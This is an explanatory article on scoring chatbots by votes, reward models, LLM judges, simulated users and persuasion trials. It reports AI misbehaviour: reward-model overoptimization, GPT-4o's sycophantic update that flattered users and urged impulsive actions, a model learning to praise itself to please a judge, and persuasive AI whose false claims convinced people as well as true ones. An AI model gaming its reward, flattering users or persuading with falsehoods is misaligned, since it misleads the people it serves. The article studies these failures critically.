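Even with unlimited money, researchers couldn't learn what the other reply would have done for Dana herself, or write an answer key for questions on which people disagree. Suppose a very large trial finds that asking about rent helps people find work two weeks sooner, on average, but makes them less likely to confide in the friend who asked. A larger trial would measure both effects more precisely, but people who care more about the friendship would still choose the other reply.

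## What is scored in place of consequences

Chatbot developers can't wait six months to see how a reply worked out for the user. Instead, they can show the user, or a paid rater, two possible replies, ask which is better, and get an answer within a minute. These votes are now a standard way to score open-ended conversation, and companies use them both to rank finished chatbots and to train new ones.

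### From votes to ratings

A single vote shows only which of two replies someone preferred. To rank many chatbots, researchers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each chatbot a rating $R$ and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

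A computer then finds the ratings that make the actual votes as likely as possible. On this scale, which matches the Elo scale in chess, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons, and a 200-point lead about 76 per cent.

The model can compare two chatbots even if nobody has voted on that pair. If A beats B 64 per cent of the time and B beats C 64 per cent of the time, the model puts A 200 points ahead of C and predicts that A will win 76 per cent of their comparisons. This saves a lot of voting, since 100 chatbots form 4,950 pairs. But if people who saw A and C side by side preferred C, no set of ratings could fit all three results.

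A rating also depends on who votes. If 60 per cent of voters like a chatty style and choose chatbot A over B 80 per cent of the time, while the other voters choose A 30 per cent of the time, A wins 60 per cent of all votes and has a 70-point lead in the ratings. If only 40 per cent of voters liked a chatty style, the same two chatbots would each win half the votes and neither would lead.

### The chatbot arena

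The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two unnamed chatbots and votes for one or declares a tie. New prompts arrive every day, so chatbots can't memorise the answers as they might with a fixed test.

Visitors vote on what they have just read. Someone in Dana's position would vote before she had looked for a job, and someone asking about a medicine may not be able to tell whether the answer is right. A chatbot can therefore gain votes by appealing to readers in other ways. In April 2025 Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. Arena's operators later said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version had been customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reports that Karpathy became suspicious of the rankings when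 a Gemini model that had done less well in his own experience came first by a wide margin.

Willison mentions that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length also tend to do better, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and topics popular on the site. In 2024 the operators began offering a corrected ranking, which adds length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how chatbots would compare if their replies looked alike. The correction only works for features that someone has thought to measure, and flattery is much harder to measure than the number of bullet points.

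*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made the most detailed criticism. It examined records of 2 million votes and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before the Llama 4 release. Companies could test several versions and publish only the best score, which would then probably be partly due to good luck.

To demonstrate this, researchers secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the difference was ordinary noise, since the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. But a company that can enter a model twice and publish the better score benefits from that noise.

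The two sides disagree about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their text gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched chatbots, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical versions would be rated about 14 points too high.

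Real differences between versions, however, would still appear in new votes. Arena regards this as an advantage, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Voting does that only if the version voters like best is also best for the people who will use it.

Singh and colleagues also argued that companies could train on the votes and prompts they received. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM as the judge, so the result doesn't measure human votes. ArenaHard's rankings are usually very similar to Arena's, with a correlation of 98.6 per cent, but this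 may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. Neither side is neutral, since many of the critics worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena was defending its own ranking.

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several private versions of a model. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the model's release. This should remove most of the gains due to luck, but it can't correct for what voters overlook.

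### Training a model of the voters

Training a chatbot takes far more scores than people can supply, so companies train a reward model to predict people's votes. This is an LLM adapted to read a prompt and a reply and return a single number, $r$. For each pair of replies that people have compared, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}.$$

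The fraction is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. The loss is small if the reward model scores the preferred reply much higher than the rejected one. The company then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for votes, which are already a proxy for consequences.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a chatbot is trained too hard on such a proxy. Having people judge every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of replies and used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models to imitate it. They then used a small model's scores to choose among the chatbot's replies or to train the chatbot, and checked the resulting replies with the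 large model, whose scores they treated as the truth.

The simplest method they tested was to generate $n$ replies and keep the one the small model liked best. The true score closely followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected replies have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, $\alpha$ represents the early benefit of selection, and $\beta$ represents the harm from following the small model's mistakes. The table shows the formula's results for the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

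| Replies to choose from | Distance $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The small model's own score keeps rising down the table, so someone who saw only that score would keep optimizing. Gao and colleagues chose their formula from tests with up to 1,000 replies, and the formula correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the true score also rose and then fell, although the formula was slightly different.

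If the small model's errors were only random, the researchers would have selected some replies that scored well by luck, and the true score would have risen more slowly than the small model's score, but it wouldn't have fallen. Since it did fall, they were also selecting replies that the small model systematically overrated.

Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than guessing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of more comparisons, so a company can't use their work to calculate how many it needs.

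Removing the reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes a similar rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, when researchers trained chatbots directly on preferences. Smaller models tended to exaggerate simple features such as response length. Correcting for length didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

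These experiments only compare a proxy with a better judge of the same replies. Even a chatbot at the peak of the curve has learned to write replies that the judge rates highly, and nobody has checked what happens to people who take its advice.

### The update that flattered people

This went wrong for OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

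OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once. For this update, it had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It did not estimate how much the buttons contributed.

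The tests before release had not revealed the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the good test results over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admits that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret the advice they were given, but less when they never learn that it was bad. If Dana follows the chatbot's advice to rest for the summer and finds a job in the autumn, she may remain grateful for it even if she could have had a better job in June.

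OpenAI also promised to block releases based on experts' doubts, even when the metrics look good. This check is sensible for a finished model, but a search produces thousands of candidates, and experts can't spend hours with each one.

### Judges with a checklist

A vote gives one verdict on a whole reply. A rubric divides the verdict into separate criteria, and an LLM can judge whether a reply meets each one. Suppose someone writes this rubric for replies to Dana:

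| Criterion | Points | "Take the summer off" | "How many months' rent?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathises with her | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Finds out how long her savings will last | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Tells her to take time off without knowing her finances | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Total | | −3 | 5 |

Dividing by the 8 points available gives the question about rent a score of about 0.63 and the comforting reply a score of about −0.38, or 0 if the evaluator doesn't allow negative scores. In reinforcement learning, these scores are the rewards. A reply that sympathised and then asked about her savings would score 1, so the rubric can lead the chatbot to a better reply than either of Sam's. The rubric also gives partial credit, which many exact checks do not.

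But whoever wrote this rubric decided that Dana's finances matter more than her need for sympathy. If she needs a few weeks' rest, the rubric penalises the right advice. Experts can write better rubrics and test how well an LLM applies them. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, 262 doctors helped write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI found that its LLM judge agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. On GDPval, OpenAI's later collection of professional tasks, the automatic judge agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent agreement among the experts.

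These are good results for the judges, but they show how often experts disagree. And a judge that is right on average may still have biases that training can exploit. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues documented several in 2023, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. When they swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts only 65 per cent of the time. They also padded some answers by repeating list items in different words. Two other LLM judges preferred the padded answer in 91 per cent of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9 per cent. The researchers had too little data to be sure whether judges favour their own writing.

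Newer judges are probably harder to fool, and asking for each verdict twice, with the order reversed the second time, removes much of the order effect. Training will still tend to exploit any biases that remain.

Several groups trained models on rubrics in 2025. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues used them for questions about medicine and science. Their best method scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training in which the judge gave each answer one overall mark. Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues had an LLM write a checklist for each instruction and used the checklists to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which improved on all five of their benchmarks.

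These results suggest that training can improve answers on tasks without an answer key. But LLMs also judged many of the tests, including HealthBench, so some of the improvement may come from learning what LLM judges score highly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Zenan Huang and colleagues found that flattery again raised the score, this time from an LLM judge. Their model learned to open with praise for the user's question and to praise its own answer, so they had to add criteria that penalised both.

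### Conversations with simulated people

Votes and rubrics usually score one reply at a time. Researchers can score a whole conversation without recruiting people by having an LLM play the other person. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) is an environment for this with 90 scenarios and 40 characters. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer's private goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90. Each character can speak, gesture, act or leave, and the conversation lasts at most 20 turns.

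A judge then scores each character on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Range |
|---|---|
| Achieving the character's goal | 0 to 10 |
| Behaving believably | 0 to 10 |
| Gaining useful knowledge | 0 to 10 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 |
| Effect on the relationship | −5 to 5 |
| Following social rules and laws | −10 to 0 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 |

This covers much more than a vote does, including how the conversation affected the relationship. The overall score is the average of the seven scores, which requires deciding how much each one matters. Suppose one seller fully achieves his goal, for 10 points, but ruins a friendship, for −5. Another gets halfway to his goal, for 5, and leaves the friendship unchanged, for 0. If they do equally well on everything else, they get the same overall score, though most people would probably prefer the second seller as a friend.

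Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with those of paid workers on 200 conversations. GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for the workers in judging goals, money and relationships. On conversations between models, its scores correlated with the workers' at only 0.33 for gaining knowledge and 0.22 for keeping secrets. The workers agreed only moderately with one another. A chatbot trained on GPT-4's scores could therefore get worse at keeping secrets without losing many points.

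*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) tested such training, using GPT-4's ratings as the signal. By those ratings, a small model became roughly as good as GPT-4 at achieving goals. Human raters scored it lower, and the researchers concluded that LLM judges overestimate models trained specifically for social interaction. Gao and colleagues had simulated this problem, but here the better judge was real people. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) notes that several later training methods were tested only on SOTOPIA and its harder subset, which makes it hard to know whether the skills carry over to anything else.

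A search can use simulated partners to choose among candidate chatbots if they rank the chatbots in the same order as real people would, even if they don't behave exactly like people. In a promising study reported in 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

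A survey answer is very different from a reaction to bad news, though, and SOTOPIA's simulated partners are based on invented biographies instead of two-hour interviews. On the hardest SOTOPIA scenarios, GPT-4 achieved its goals significantly less often than people did. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) links many episodes together, and models with a simple form of memory achieved their goals less well over time, while people did consistently well. These models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may be better partners. The best test would be to give the same chatbots to real people and to simulated versions of those people, then see whether both groups rank the chatbots in the same order.

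Even if a simulated user talked much like a real one, the simulation wouldn't show the later consequences. A simulated Dana can say that she found work in September, but this is only an LLM's guess about what would happen.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

The alternative is to follow real people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial of this kind, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups, one for each combination of three ways of using the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The outcomes included loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

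The first version of the study reported some effects of voice and topic. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, even though the conversations differed between groups. With about 109 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed small effects. It took four weeks and more than 300,000 messages, yet using its outcomes as scores would have given little basis for choosing among the nine chatbot versions.

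People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavier use harmed them, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. These much larger samples can't remove the ambiguity, because those users also chose how much to use ChatGPT.

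Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so it also can't show whether using one makes people more or less lonely than not using one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, with people who played word games. Over three weeks, the researchers found no significant difference in people's social health. Loneliness is close to what people care about, but these trials suggest that moderate use over a few weeks changes it too little, or too variably, to provide a useful score.

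### Counting donations

Persuasion is much easier to measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including elite debaters and professional fundraisers. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

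In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. 2,888 people took part, and the persuasive conversations typically lasted ten minutes.

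The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with a neutral chat. The attitude figures include only people who also answered the later survey.

| | AI | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the policy, straight afterwards | 12.9 | 7.3 |
| Agreement with the policy, 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 | 0.4, not significant |
| Share of the £1 bonus donated, straight afterwards | 21.3 | 6.6 |
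| Share of a new £1 bonus donated, about 4.5 months later | Not detectable | Not detectable |

The AI system raised an extra 21 pence per person, more than three times as much as the canvassers. This is strong evidence about small donations after a text conversation, because the researchers assigned people at random and counted real money. It is weaker evidence about large donations or face-to-face persuasion. Canvassers normally work in person, where they may have advantages they lose in writing.

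The donation also has most of the properties that Wei lists for a verifiable task. Everyone can agree on the amount, the result arrives within minutes, and larger donations get higher scores. A company that wanted to train a chatbot to raise money would have a much better score to work with than any of the measures of loneliness.

But the amount donated doesn't show whether the conversation was good for the donor. She might give 50 pence because she has learned what the charity does and wants to help, or because she felt pressured or believed something false, and the score would be the same. A chatbot that collected money for a fraudulent charity could score just as well.

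In the attitude experiments, conversations that contained more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the debaters disappeared. A search that scored chatbots by persuasiveness would therefore favour those that made more claims, with little pressure for the claims to be true.

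Adding a satisfaction rating wouldn't necessarily help. People in the donation experiment rated the AI system as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, and felt they had learned more from it. It might be better to give donors an independent account of the charity a few weeks later and ask whether they would still have given the money. That would be slower and more expensive, and donors might defend a decision they had already made. It would also leave out the children the charity helps, who also have an interest in the donation.

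Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 sample conversations and withheld the rest. The conversations often contained personal details, and anyone who had the transcripts and their measured effects could have used the data to train a more persuasive model.
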